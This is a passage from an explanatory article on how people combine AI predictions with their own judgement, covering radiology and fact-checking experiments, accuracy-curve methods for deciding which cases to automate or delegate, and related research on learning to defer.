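If a model is right, its errors should be unrelated to the other radiologists' reports and to the AI's prediction. The J-statistic measures how far the data depart from this, so lower is better. Tests favoured the first model over each of the others, with p-values below 0.001, but did not distinguish the second from the third. The best model therefore describes a radiologist who gives her own signal nearly its full weight, gives the AI about a quarter of its full weight, and double-counts the information they share.

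The evidence for signal dependence neglect is firmer than the evidence for AI neglect. In a robustness check, the researchers replaced the radiologists' reported probabilities with recalibrated ones that match how often the findings were present. The weights in the first model then became 0.60 and 0.64, which are well below 1 but almost equal, so there is little sign that radiologists underweight the AI relative to their own judgement. The first model still fitted far better than the other two, which supports signal dependence neglect, although all three fitted worse than before. The researchers had not registered the model comparison in advance, but it also favoured the first model when they included all the findings with AI predictions.

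### Why double-counting is needed to explain the harm

The first of the two propositions in the radiology paper shows that AI neglect alone can't make a person's decisions worse. When the researchers simulated radiologists who had only this error, the AI improved their reports at every level of its prediction, though less than it would improve a Bayesian's. When the AI was uncertain, it made reports worse only in the model with double-counting.

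The models also differ on which direction reports should move. When the AI's prediction was between 0.2 and 0.6, radiologists who saw it reported higher probabilities than those who did not. Correctly combining the prediction with their own information would have lowered their reports on average. The base rate averages only about 15% across the two findings, so an AI prediction of 0.3, taken by itself, looks like evidence for disease. But the radiologist has already seen the same suspicious features in the image, and what the AI adds may be evidence against disease.

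With the weights estimated in the first model, an AI prediction of 0.3 raises a radiologist's unaided report of 0.25 to about 0.32, and a prediction of 0.05 lowers it to about 0.22. The decrease will usually be an improvement, because findings are rarely present when the AI gives such a low number, but the increase will often be a mistake.

For a more direct test, the researchers compared the evidence the AI would provide if it were independent with what it actually added to the radiologist's own report, and divided the readings accordingly. The table shows how seeing the prediction changed the distance from the diagnostic standard, so negative numbers are improvements.

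| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Observed | Correct reasoning | AI neglect only | AI neglect and double-counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, evidence not overstated | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 | −0.143 | −0.018 |
| Right direction, evidence overstated | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 | −0.008 | +0.001 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 | −0.060 | +0.023 |

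The observed effects, weighted by their shares, add up to about +0.002, so a substantial gain in a quarter of the readings cancels out smaller losses in the rest. Only the model with double-counting predicts the right sign in all three rows, but it is much less accurate on size. In the first row it predicts less than a fifth of the observed improvement, and the model with AI neglect alone comes closer. The grouping also depends on the radiologist's unaided report, so chance errors in that report may have made the observed differences larger.

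Another possible explanation is that radiologists fear being sued for missing a disease, and so revise their probabilities upwards but never downwards. The researchers tested a simple version of this, in which a radiologist reports the higher of her own probability and the AI's. That version cannot explain why the AI helped when it was confident that a finding was absent, because radiologists lowered their reported probabilities in those cases.

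### Differences between radiologists

The weights of 0.26 and 0.88 describe the group as a whole. The researchers also estimated weights for each radiologist, which varied considerably, and 48% of participants became more accurate on average with the AI. If a hospital could identify such radiologists in advance, it could show the predictions only to them.

Yu and colleagues looked for characteristics that predict which radiologists would benefit from the AI, using data on 140 of the radiologists and 15 findings. The AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a decrease of 1.4 points, while unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and having used AI tools before did not predict who would benefit.

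Radiologists who made larger errors without the AI did not reliably benefit more from it. Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and the benefit on another. When they used the same patients for both, regression to the mean made weaker radiologists appear to gain much more.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with all 227 radiologists. Martin counted a report as accurate if it was on the same side of 0.5 as the experts' average. By this measure, accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. (These figures are much higher than the 73% of follow-up decisions that matched the standard for the two main findings, partly because Martin included many rarer findings that are easy to rule out.)

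Accuracy alone was again a weak predictor, with a p-value of 0.052. But Martin also measured the gap between each radiologist's average confidence and her actual accuracy. Radiologists whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained 0.69 percentage points less from the AI than others with similar confidence gaps. Those whose confidence gap was one standard deviation smaller gained 0.49 points more than others with similar accuracy.

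It makes sense that people who know how reliable they are would be better at deciding when to defer, but the result about confidence is not very robust. Its p-value rises from 0.026 to 0.054 if each radiologist counts equally, and to 0.24 with a finer measure of calibration. The differences are also small. For now, a hospital choosing which radiologists see the predictions would do better to test how each of them responds to the AI on a sample of cases, as Yu and colleagues advise.

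### Assigning the cases

Agarwal and colleagues then asked how a hospital should divide its cases between the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. For each value of the prediction x, the hospital chooses the option with the lowest total cost:

total cost = m × V(x) + C.

In this formula, V(x) is the decision loss, the expected harm from wrong decisions measured in missed diseases, not the accuracy curve. m is the dollar cost of one missed disease, and C is the cost of the radiologist's time. The researchers set C at $10 per case, roughly what they paid per patient, or zero if the AI decides alone. They used the same $10 whether or not the radiologist saw the prediction, because radiologists took a very similar amount of time either way.

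A false alarm also counts towards V(x), but less than a missed disease does. The researchers inferred how much each mistake counted from the participants' recommendations. The median participant acted as if a false alarm did about half as much harm as a missed disease. Participants varied a lot, and some acted as if a false alarm did more harm.

Nobody knows the right value of m, so the researchers solved the problem for a wide range. The formula implies that a radiologist is worth paying for only if she reduces the decision loss by at least 10/m. She has to prevent the equivalent of at least one missed disease in every ten cases if a missed disease costs $100, and one in every thousand if it costs $10,000.

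For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost all cases alone if a missed disease costs less than $100. As that cost rises, more cases should go to radiologists, up to 51%, and in most of these the radiologist should not see the AI's prediction. The AI should decide the other 49% alone however costly a missed disease is, because for the predictions it makes in those cases, it makes better decisions than a radiologist does with or without its help.

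The result would be very different if radiologists combined the information correctly, because they would see the prediction in every case they read. With the cost of a missed disease set at $10,000, they would decide 79% of cases. The AI would decide the other 21% alone, because a radiologist would reach the same decision.

When radiologists read every case alone, their decision loss is equivalent to 12.4 missed diseases per 100 cases. The best assignment lowers this loss. It also saves $4.90 of the $10 cost per case, because about half of the cases are no longer read by a radiologist.

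These shares for actual radiologists come directly from the decisions in the experiment, not from the Grether model or the estimates of b and d, so the doubts about AI neglect do not affect them. They do depend on the diagnostic standard and on CheXpert. The AI would presumably get fewer cases under a standard that ranked it lower, and a better model would probably get more.

The calculation also treats one finding at a time. A radiologist who has to read an X-ray for other reasons will spend little extra time on airspace opacity, so automating that one finding would save much less than $10. The approach fits best when the treating doctor wants to know about a particular condition. The researchers assumed that radiologists would behave as they did in the experiment, but radiologists might change their expectations if they knew that the AI had already removed the easy cases. The researchers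 did not test the assignment on new patients.

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses the data to develop a more flexible way of assigning cases. Its method estimates from past decisions how each option is likely to turn out, so an organisation can work out a new assignment without retraining the system when the cost of its experts' time changes. The method does not require a theory of why people respond to predictions as they do.

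Few other datasets can be used to test such methods. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) describes the data from this experiment as the only suitable public dataset with radiologists' assessments both with and without AI. It repeated its analysis on two larger collections of X-rays, but had to simulate how the AI would influence radiologists.

### Experience with AI in practice

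The experiment could not show whether radiologists get better at using an AI over months or years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists across 117,063 scans in a US hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive flags in the first year and 12% by the second. Some still rejected about half after five years.

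If the same happened with chest X-rays, radiologists would give the AI more weight and the best assignment of cases would change. But the field data do not show whether the radiologists became more accurate. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them carefully. The hospital's AI also gave a yes or no instead of a probability, so the study can't show whether radiologists learned to allow for the overlap between the AI's information and their own. If they came to trust the AI more without learning this, double-counting could do more harm than it did in the experiment.

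## Finding the optimal policy from an accuracy curve

To compare three ways of handling each case, the researchers in the radiology study had to observe radiologists both with and without the AI's prediction. An organisation has many other options, such as showing a rough category instead of the exact prediction, showing only some predictions, or automating one answer but not the other. Each choice may change how people weigh the AI's evidence and how hard they look for their own. There are too many options to test one by one, and the accuracy of forecasting their effects with a model of human reasoning depends on how accurate the model is.

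Agarwal and colleagues developed a different approach for their fact-checking study. They show people the AI's exact prediction, measure how accurate people are at each value of it, and use the resulting curve to calculate how well any other policy would perform. They call the curve a "sufficient statistic" because, under one key assumption, it is all an organisation needs to know about people's behaviour. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) set out the calculation and the rules that follow from it in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, a plan for the experiment written before they had estimated the curve.

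### The accuracy curve and the key assumption

The accuracy curve V(x) gives people's accuracy when they see a prediction of x, so if V(0.9) is 0.80, they are right in 80% of cases with a prediction of 0.9. An organisation can estimate the curve by showing people the exact predictions, checking their answers against the correct ones, and averaging over cases with similar predictions. If it already shows its staff every prediction, it may have the data it needs, provided it also knows the correct answers.

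The curve reflects everything that affects accuracy, including what people know, how much effort they make, and how they weigh the AI's evidence against their own. It doesn't show how much each influence contributes, but the organisation doesn't need to know, because the best policy for a given curve is the same whatever caused its shape.

It is harder to infer from exact predictions how accurate people will be with messages they haven't seen yet. Agarwal and colleagues assume that a message from the AI affects a person's accuracy only through the probability of "yes" it conveys, so its wording makes no difference. Under this assumption, if 80% of the statements labelled "likely true" are true, people who see that label are as accurate as people who see "0.8".

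The assumption also means that people's accuracy depends only on the average prediction behind a message. Suppose an organisation sends the same message for cases where the AI predicts 0.5 and cases where it predicts 0.9, and the two are equally common. Of the cases with this message, 70% are "yes". People who receive it would be as accurate as people who are told that the AI's prediction is 0.7.

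Withholding the prediction then counts as a message too. People who see no prediction but know that 65% of statements are true are in the same position as people who see a prediction of 0.65, so their accuracy should be V(0.65). A curve measured only on people who saw the AI's predictions can therefore forecast the accuracy of people who don't see them.

### Which messages are possible

Suppose an AI makes only four predictions, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and all four are equally common. Half of all cases are then "yes". The organisation can show people the exact prediction. It can send the same message for the 0.4 and 0.6 cases, so people learn only that the probability is 0.5. It can combine 0.1 with 0.4 to convey 0.25, and 0.6 with 0.9 to convey 0.75. If it withholds everything, it conveys 0.5 in every case. It can also randomise, for example by attaching one message to all the 0.4 cases and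 a random half of the 0.1 cases, which conveys 0.3.

A truthful message always conveys the average of the predictions behind it. Combining predictions therefore moves them closer together and leaves the overall average unchanged, here at 0.5. Mathematicians call the result a mean-preserving contraction of the original distribution. This limits what an organisation can truthfully convey. In the example, it can't convey 0.95, because the AI never predicts above 0.9. It can convey 0.2 in some cases, but not in half of all cases, because the lower half of the predictions averages 0.25.

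Conversely, every mean-preserving contraction results from some truthful policy. *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* (2026) gives a recent statement of this result, which comes from information design, the branch of economics that studies how someone who controls information should disclose it to someone who will act on it. The organisation can therefore search over distributions of conveyed probabilities without considering all the ways to express them. The key assumption puts the organisation's problem in the class where only the average matters. According to *Persuasion and Matching*, economists have made much more progress on this class than on the general case.

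### Choosing the best policy

Once the organisation has settled on a conveyed probability x, it can let a person decide, answer "yes" or answer "no". The accuracies of these options are V(x), x and 1−x. The best it can do is

W(x) = max{V(x), x, 1−x}.

Let F be the distribution of the AI's predictions and G the distribution of the probabilities that the organisation conveys. The organisation solves this problem:

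maximise the average of W(x) under G, where G is any mean-preserving contraction of F.

The organisation uses the solution to decide which predictions to combine, if any. It then delegates a case if V(x) is at least max(x, 1−x), and otherwise automates the case with the more likely answer. If a person has to make every decision, the organisation solves the same problem with V in place of W.

The answer depends on whether V is convex. A curve is convex if a straight line between any two points on it never passes below the curve. On a convex curve, the average height at 0.4 and 0.6 is at least the height at 0.5, and the same is true of any other group of predictions and their average. Combining predictions therefore can't raise average accuracy. If V is convex, so is W, because x and 1−x are straight lines and the highest of several convex curves is itself convex. This leads to three rules:

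- If V is convex and never below max(x, 1−x), delegate every case and show the exact prediction.
- If V is convex but below max(x, 1−x) for some predictions, automate those cases and show the exact prediction in the rest.
- If V is not convex, consider combining some predictions into a single message.

The first rule applies to a person who reasons correctly, puts in the same effort whatever the AI predicts, and has a signal of her own that is independent of the prediction given the true answer. Suppose that she settles on some way of using her own evidence, and that it leads her to answer "yes" in a fraction h₁ of the cases that really are "yes" and "no" in a fraction h₀ of those that really are "no". Her accuracy is then

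x·h₁ + (1−x)·h₀,

which is a straight line in x. Each way of using her evidence gives a different line, and a person who reasons correctly is always on the highest one. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex. Always answering "yes" gives the line x, and always answering "no" gives the line 1−x, so her accuracy can't be below either of them.

A person who under-responds may be on the wrong line. The fact-checker in the earlier 200-claim example used only her own evidence, which was right 80% of the time, so her V(x) is 0.8 for every x. A flat line is convex, but this one is below max(x, 1−x) when x is less than 0.2 or more than 0.8, so the second rule applies. The organisation should automate the claims with these confident predictions and leave the rest to her, with or without showing her the AI's predictions, since she ignores them.

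### A worked example

Suppose people have the following accuracy with the four-prediction AI, and that V(0.5) is 0.65.

| AI prediction | Accuracy of automation | Accuracy of a person who sees it, V(x) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Automate ("no") |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.68 | Delegate |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.68 | Delegate |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Automate ("yes") |

These values fit a convex curve, so the organisation should automate the 0.1 and 0.9 cases and show people the exact prediction in the other half. The next table compares this policy with the alternatives.

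| Policy | Average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | V(0.5) | 65% |
| Person sees every prediction | (0.80 + 0.68 + 0.68 + 0.80) / 4 | 74% |
| Full automation | (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.90) / 4 | 75% |
| Selective automation, predictions withheld | (0.90 + 0.65 + 0.65 + 0.90) / 4 | 77.5% |
| Selective automation, predictions shown | (0.90 + 0.68 + 0.68 + 0.90) / 4 | 79% |

If people have to decide every case, showing them the predictions adds nine percentage points. After selective automation, it adds only 1.5, because most of the AI's information is in its confident predictions and people no longer see those cases. People learn little more from a prediction of 0.4 or 0.6 than that the case could go either way.

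Whether the organisation shows the predictions also affects which cases it should automate. Suppose V is a straight line between the values given above, and the AI makes many different predictions, spread symmetrically around 0.5. If people see the exact prediction, the organisation should automate cases below about 0.27 and above about 0.73, where max(x, 1−x) exceeds V(x). If it withholds the predictions and people are equally good at recognising "yes" and "no" cases, they get 65% of the delegated cases right whatever the hidden prediction. The organisation should then automate everything below 0.35 and above 0.65. If the predictions were not symmetrical, it would also have to consider how each borderline case changes the average prediction among the delegated cases, because this average determines people's accuracy on all of them.

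The organisation can include other goals in V, such as saving staff time, if it can measure them and they also depend only on the conveyed probability. In the example, delegating a 0.4 or 0.6 case with the prediction shown raises accuracy by eight percentage points, which is worthwhile if a person's time costs less than 8% of the value of a correct answer. If the organisation withholds predictions, delegating raises accuracy by only five points, so the person's time must cost less than 5% of that value.

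An organisation may also consider an AI's mistakes worse than a person's, for instance because they are harder to notice and correct. Raghu and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the AI's errors by a constant. In the example, people make twice as many errors as the AI on the 0.1 and 0.9 cases, so the organisation should still automate these unless it considers an AI error more than twice as bad as a human one. In Raghu and colleagues' data on eye disease, the algorithm made no errors on a large group of images, so no multiplier would weaken the case for automating those.

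Agarwal and colleagues' method also extends to questions with more than two possible answers. The accuracy curve then becomes a function of several probabilities, so estimating it takes more data, and the organisation has more ways to disclose information.

### When combining predictions helps

Suppose people do the most research when the AI's prediction is 0.5, and do less when it is even slightly higher or lower. V(0.5) might still be 0.65, but V(0.4) and V(0.6) might be only 0.62. A person who sees "0.6" instead of "0.5" gets a little more information from the AI, but investigating less reduces their accuracy by more than that information raises it.

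The curve now has a peak at 0.5, so it is no longer convex. Selective automation with the predictions shown gives an accuracy of (0.90 + 0.62 + 0.62 + 0.90) / 4, or 76%. Withholding the predictions in the delegated cases gives 77.5%, as before. In those cases, showing people the exact prediction is still more accurate than automating (0.62 versus 0.60), but it is no longer the best option.

We can check that no other policy does better. We draw a line from a height of 0.90 at x = 0.1 down to 0.65 at x = 0.4, flat to x = 0.6, and back up to 0.90 at x = 0.9. This line is convex, and W never rises above it, provided V has no other peaks between the values given. Whatever the organisation discloses, its accuracy is therefore at most the average height of the line over the probabilities it conveys. Because the line is convex, combining predictions can't raise that average, so accuracy is at most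 the line's average height over the original four predictions, which is (0.90 + 0.65 + 0.65 + 0.90) / 4, or 77.5%. Withholding the 0.4 and 0.6 predictions achieves this.

Under-response can also make V non-convex, in which case the organisation may want to combine confident predictions. Suppose a fact-checker's own evidence always gives odds of 4 to 1, and she treats the AI's odds as their square root. When the AI predicts 0.9, she treats its odds of 9 to 1 as 3 to 1, so she follows her own evidence and is right 80% of the time. When the AI predicts 1, she follows it and is always right. If the two predictions are equally common, she gets 90% of these cases right.

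Now suppose the organisation sends her the same message for both. It conveys 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, which she treats as about 4.4 to 1. This is just enough to outweigh contrary evidence, so she answers "yes" every time and is right in 95% of cases. The less precise message helps because she now follows the AI on the 0.9 cases as well. But if the organisation can automate these cases, it will get the same 95% without combining predictions, so combining confident predictions is mainly useful where a person has to make the decision.

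The best way to combine predictions depends on where the curve bends. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) discusses a standard solution called upper censorship, in which the sender discloses everything below a cut-off exactly and sends a single message for everything above it. If the sender must also provide a minimum amount of information, the range of exact disclosure widens as that minimum rises.

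### When the assumption holds

Agarwal and colleagues assume that a person first receives the message, then gathers her own information, and then decides. The key assumption holds if the message affects what information she finds and how she uses it only through the probability it conveys.

In the simplest case, a person uses Bayes' rule correctly, and her own signal is independent of the AI's prediction given the true answer. The message then affects her belief only through its odds, x/(1−x). The 2024 plan gave only this example, but the later paper shows that the assumption covers much more.

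The accuracy curve V accounts for effort crowd-out. If a person decides how hard to investigate by weighing the gain in accuracy against the trouble, her effort depends on how sure the message makes her, and therefore on x. Her accuracy may be low at x = 0.9 because she barely looks into those cases, but V(0.9) already includes this effect. The organisation doesn't have to measure her effort or how burdensome she finds it.

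The assumption also allows for Grether-type errors. AI neglect and overconfidence change the weights, but the message still enters the sum only as the log-odds of x. The method can therefore find the best policy for people who reason badly, as long as they would make the same mistakes with any message that conveyed the same probability.

### When the assumption fails

Signal dependence is the main difficulty. As an extreme case, suppose that a person and an AI have exactly the same information. When the AI predicts 0.5, she can only guess, and she is right half the time. Now suppose the organisation sends the same message whether the AI is certain of "yes" or certain of "no", and the two are equally common. This message also conveys 0.5, but she already knows the answer each time, so she is always right. The same x therefore leads to an accuracy of 50% with one message and 100% with the other.

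A milder version is probably common, because cases that are easy for an AI are often easy for people too. V(0.5) comes from cases where the AI is unsure. If people also find these cases hard, V(0.5) will be lower than their accuracy on a mix of easy and hard cases where the AI's predictions average 0.5. The method would then underestimate how well people do without the AI. The error should be smaller under selective automation, where people receive only cases the AI is fairly unsure about.

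Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, criticise the assumption on these grounds. They model the overlap directly, using the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. This lets them work out the effects of double-counting, but they have to specify how the person combines the two sources, which the accuracy curve was meant to make unnecessary.

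A developer could also try to remove the overlap. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggested training AI systems to focus on information that people aren't already using, so that the two signals would be independent. Amin and colleagues also recommend training AI to predict what people miss. But such a system might be less accurate on its own, which would be a problem for an organisation that automates the system's confident predictions.

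Framing is a separate problem, because people may react differently to "likely true", a green light and "0.81" even if all three are equally informative. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this in their experiment by expressing every message as a probability, so their curve can't show whether an organisation would do better with words or colours.

Part of the method works under the weaker assumption that wording makes no difference but accuracy can depend on the whole distribution of AI predictions behind a message, not just their average. Finding the best policy is then much harder in general, because the organisation would have to know people's accuracy for every possible mixture of predictions. But if more exact information never reduces people's accuracy on average, the organisation needs only V(x) for exact predictions, which it has already measured. The best policy is then to automate where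 V(x) is below max(x, 1−x) and show the exact prediction everywhere else, as under the second rule.

The extreme case above meets this condition. The person is always right when she receives the vague message, but she would also be right if she saw the exact predictions of 0 and 1. However, an organisation can no longer use V to forecast how well people would do with vaguer messages, so it can't tell how much accuracy it would lose by withholding or simplifying the prediction.

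Double-counting can violate even the weaker condition. In the earlier clinic example, the radiologist got 150 of 180 patients right when she went by their notes, and 120 right when she saw the AI's prediction of 0.67 and double-counted the shadow. Suppose the clinic also has 180 patients who are the mirror image of these, with a prediction of 0.33. If the clinic sends her the same message for both groups, the message amounts to a prediction of 0.5, so she goes by the notes and gets 83% right, compared with 67% if she sees the exact predictions.

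An organisation couldn't detect this problem from V alone, because every point on the curve comes from people who saw exact predictions. It would have to withhold or combine the predictions in some cases and compare people's accuracy with the forecast. Agarwal and colleagues made this kind of comparison in the second stage of their experiment.

### How the method differs from triage

Triage methods assume that a person's accuracy on a given kind of case is fixed. If an organisation delegates a set of cases without showing the predictions, with a triage method one would estimate people's accuracy from how often they were right on such cases in the past, when they were judging the full range of cases. Agarwal and colleagues instead average the predictions for the delegated cases and use the value of V at that average.

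In the earlier example of one-sided automation, where the AI settles only the likely truths, overall accuracy is

(accuracy on delegated cases) × (share delegated) + (average prediction on automated cases) × (share automated).

The two methods differ only in the first term, which is 61.2% by the triage estimate and 65.3% by the accuracy curve. The second figure is higher because the curve accounts for people expecting more falsehoods.

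The correction is largest when an organisation automates mostly one answer, as the four-prediction example shows. Suppose that people who see no predictions get 65% of cases right, whatever the AI's hidden prediction is. If the organisation automates only the 0.9 cases, the average prediction in the remaining cases falls from 0.5 to 0.37. The triage forecast for these cases is still 65%, while V(0.37) is about 69% if the curve is straight between 0.1 and 0.4. If the organisation automates both the 0.1 and the 0.9 cases, the average stays at 0.5 and both methods give 65%.

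The higher forecast depends on people knowing how the mix of cases has changed. If an organisation removes the likely truths without telling its fact-checkers, they will at first judge the remaining statements as before, and the triage estimate may be more accurate. They may adjust as they get feedback, but in many jobs feedback is slow or never comes. To get the benefit, an organisation should tell people how common each answer is among the cases they receive.

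Disclosure raises the same issue. Giacchetta and colleagues estimate the value of disclosure case by case, assuming that a person's decision depends only on what she sees in that case. But if an organisation shows only certain predictions, people may learn something from a missing one. In the four-prediction example, if the organisation showed only the 0.9 predictions, a person who saw no prediction could infer that the probability was 0.37. Agarwal and colleagues' method accounts for this by treating the missing prediction as a message that conveys 0.37.

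Agarwal and colleagues also need less data, because the key assumption replaces data on decisions made without the prediction. Estimation errors matter for both methods. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that a learned disclosure rule can do worse than never disclosing anything, by an amount limited by the size of the estimation error. With an accuracy curve, a small mistake about where to stop automating loses little accuracy, because the options are about equally accurate near the cut-off. A false peak in the estimated curve could do more harm, since it might lead the organisation to withhold useful predictions.

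Triage methods have some advantages over the V(x) method. Mozannar and Sontag train a system on samples of an expert's past decisions, using the details of each case as well as the probability of "yes", so it can learn to delegate a type of case that the expert handles unusually well. Agarwal and colleagues' basic V(x) method treats all cases with the same prediction alike, although an organisation with enough data could estimate separate curves for different types of cases or people. Raghu and colleagues also let people put the effort saved by automation into the remaining cases, whereas in the V(x) method a person's accuracy doesn't depend on how many cases the organisation delegates.

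Computer scientists have begun to relax the assumption that people's accuracy is fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou and Wynn, 2026) allows an expert's reliability to change over time because of fatigue or cognitive biases. Its system uses the expert's recent results to decide whether to delegate the next case. It can therefore respond when an expert tires, whereas an organisation that has estimated V once would have to estimate it again. However, the system learns about changes in accuracy from past results, while the accuracy curve is meant to forecast the effect of a policy that nobody has tried.

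### What the method leaves out

In Agarwal and colleagues' method, information goes only from the AI to the person. An organisation could instead ask the person first and then combine her answer with the AI's prediction. This could help when the AI is confident but occasionally wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 claims with a prediction of 0.9 are false, and a fact-checker can find conclusive evidence against five of them. Automation would get 90 right. If the organisation asked her about every claim and overruled the AI only when her evidence was conclusive, it would get 95 right, but it would have to pay for her time on all 100 claims.

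*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) develops a related idea for learning to defer. Usually, a system that consults an expert has to use the expert's answer unchanged. In this version, the system can pay for an answer and then correct it, and it learns how to do so over a series of cases.

But people may answer differently if they know what the system will do with their answers. A fact-checker who expects it to discount her judgement has a reason to report 0.95 when she believes 0.7. Agarwal and colleagues therefore left systems that ask people first out of their calculation. They estimated that, in their experiment, asking first would have added almost nothing to the accuracy of the best policy.

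They also took people's incentives as given. If an organisation paid more for correct answers, people might put in more effort when the AI is confident, which would change V and possibly the best policy. Training people to weigh the AI's evidence better might also change both. In either case, the organisation would have to estimate a new curve, because the old one describes people under the old conditions.

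The method also covers only a single message, so a person can't ask the AI for its reasons, object to them and receive a revised prediction, as she could with a chatbot. Such an exchange could help most where the person and the AI have overlapping information, because it could reveal which evidence they share. It could also give people more opportunities to report strategically.

Finally, the method covers only truthful messages. If an organisation showed 0.95 when the AI's prediction is 0.8, to compensate for under-response, people might learn to discount its predictions. The fact-checking experiment used politically neutral statements and paid participants more for correct answers. People who don't share the organisation's goals, such as those who want a political claim to be true, may respond differently to the same prediction, so an organisation that checks political claims would need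 its own accuracy curve.

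## The fact-checking experiment that tested the optimal policy

Agarwal and colleagues tested the forecasts from their accuracy curve in a two-stage experiment. In July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, always seeing the AI's exact prediction. The researchers estimated V(x) from these answers, identified the best policy, and forecast its accuracy and that of several other policies. In September 2024, 2,000 new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies, and the researchers compared the results with the forecasts.

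Agarwal and colleagues registered the trial on 10 July 2024, its official start date. The second-stage policies depended on the curve, so the researchers specified them later, with exact cut-offs, in an amendment dated 20 August. They had planned four policies with ten statements each, but added a fifth, which uses only three possible messages, because it would be a better test of the method.

### Statements from Wikipedia

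The statements came from *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a public database of 87,026 claims that annotators wrote and checked using Wikipedia. An annotator read four consecutive sentences or a table from a Wikipedia page and wrote three claims. One used only that passage, one also needed information from elsewhere, and one altered an earlier claim, for example by negating it or swapping one name for another. A different annotator then searched Wikipedia and decided whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. A claim counted as supported only if the evidence confirmed every part of it, and as refuted if the evidence contradicted any part.

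One supported claim is that Martin Berkeley wrote the screenplay of the film *Red Sundown*, based on a story by Lewis B. Patten, who often published under three other names. Checking it takes two Wikipedia pages. Few people could judge such a claim from memory, but someone willing to search can often find out whether it is true.

Agarwal and colleagues started with 78,982 of the claims. They removed the 3% with insufficient evidence, then 33,541 in which a grammar checker or GPT-4o found a possible language error. Finally, they removed 738 unsuitable claims, mostly ones whose answer changes over time, such as a person's age. This left 41,969 statements, of which 65.4% are true.

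### How GPT-4o made its predictions

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The researchers gave GPT-4o "True or False:" followed by a statement, and recorded the 20 most likely next tokens with their probabilities. The raw score is the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". For example, if "true" had a probability of 0.60 and "false" 0.30, the score would be 0.67. For 94.7% of the statements, all other tokens had a combined probability of less than 1%, so leaving them out made little difference.

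The researchers then calibrated the scores using the 200 bins described earlier. Even without web access, GPT-4o made more accurate predictions than the alternatives they tried, including the fact-checker that Aly and colleagues built.

### The task and the payment rule

Participants came from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and roughly matched the US adult population in age, sex and ethnicity. For each statement, they saw the AI prediction and a link to a Google search on the subject, and used a slider to report the probability that the statement was true. A probability above 0.5 counted as answering "true". They could use any outside source, and after answering they reported whether they had used one. They then saw the correct answer.

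Before starting, participants learned what share of the statements was true and that the AI was calibrated. They also answered comprehension questions and judged five practice statements. The completion rate was 97.7% in the first stage and 95.8% in the second.

Each correct answer earned 35 cents. Participants could also win $20 in a lottery, and more accurate probability reports improved their chances. The lottery uses a method from *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013), in which a person wins if her error is smaller than a random number. Suppose the error is the squared distance between her reported probability and the truth (1 or 0), and the random number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks a statement is 70% likely to be true has a 79% chance of winning if she reports 0.7, but only a 70% chance if she reports 1. Since she either wins the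 prize or doesn't, she does best by reporting her true belief, whether she likes or dislikes risk.

People don't always follow this logic. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) found that only 15% of participants consistently reported the truth when they had full information about such incentives. The false reports were too cautious, and people were most truthful when they did not see the numerical details. Agarwal and colleagues explained the rule in broad terms and let participants click a button to see the details. Even if participants were too cautious, this would have little effect on the main results, because moving a probability towards 0.5 doesn't change the answer unless it crosses 0.5.

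### The estimated curve

In the first stage, participants judged 73.5% of statements correctly. They would have scored 73.3% by copying the AI every time. The two averages are almost equal because participants did much better than the AI on some statements and worse on others.

| AI prediction | Accuracy of automation | Accuracy of participants who saw it, V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
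| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Participants were less accurate than the AI alone whenever its prediction was below 0.33 or above 0.69. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that some people overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true.

The curve was also approximately convex, and a formal test found no sign of a departure from convexity (p = 0.96). This makes a large bump unlikely, though the true curve could still have small ones. The curve had no peak in the middle, so effort crowd-out was too weak to make a vaguer message work better.

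For a curve of this shape, the best policy is selective automation, with the exact predictions shown for the cases people judge. Here, that means automatically answering "false" when the prediction is below 0.33 and "true" when it is above 0.69. Participants judge the statements in between, about 45% of the total.

### The five policies

The second stage compared this policy with four others. The forecasts in the table come from the first-stage curve. For the policy that shows every prediction and automates nothing, the forecast is the accuracy observed in the first stage, which used that policy.

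| Policy | Automated predictions | What participants saw | Forecast accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective automation, predictions shown | Below 0.33 and above 0.69 | Exact prediction | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Selective automation, predictions withheld | Below 0.40 and above 0.67 | 0.57 every time | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| No automation, predictions shown | None | Exact prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% |
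| No automation, "stoplight" | None | 0.24, 0.57 or 0.81 | 73.2% | 72.5% |
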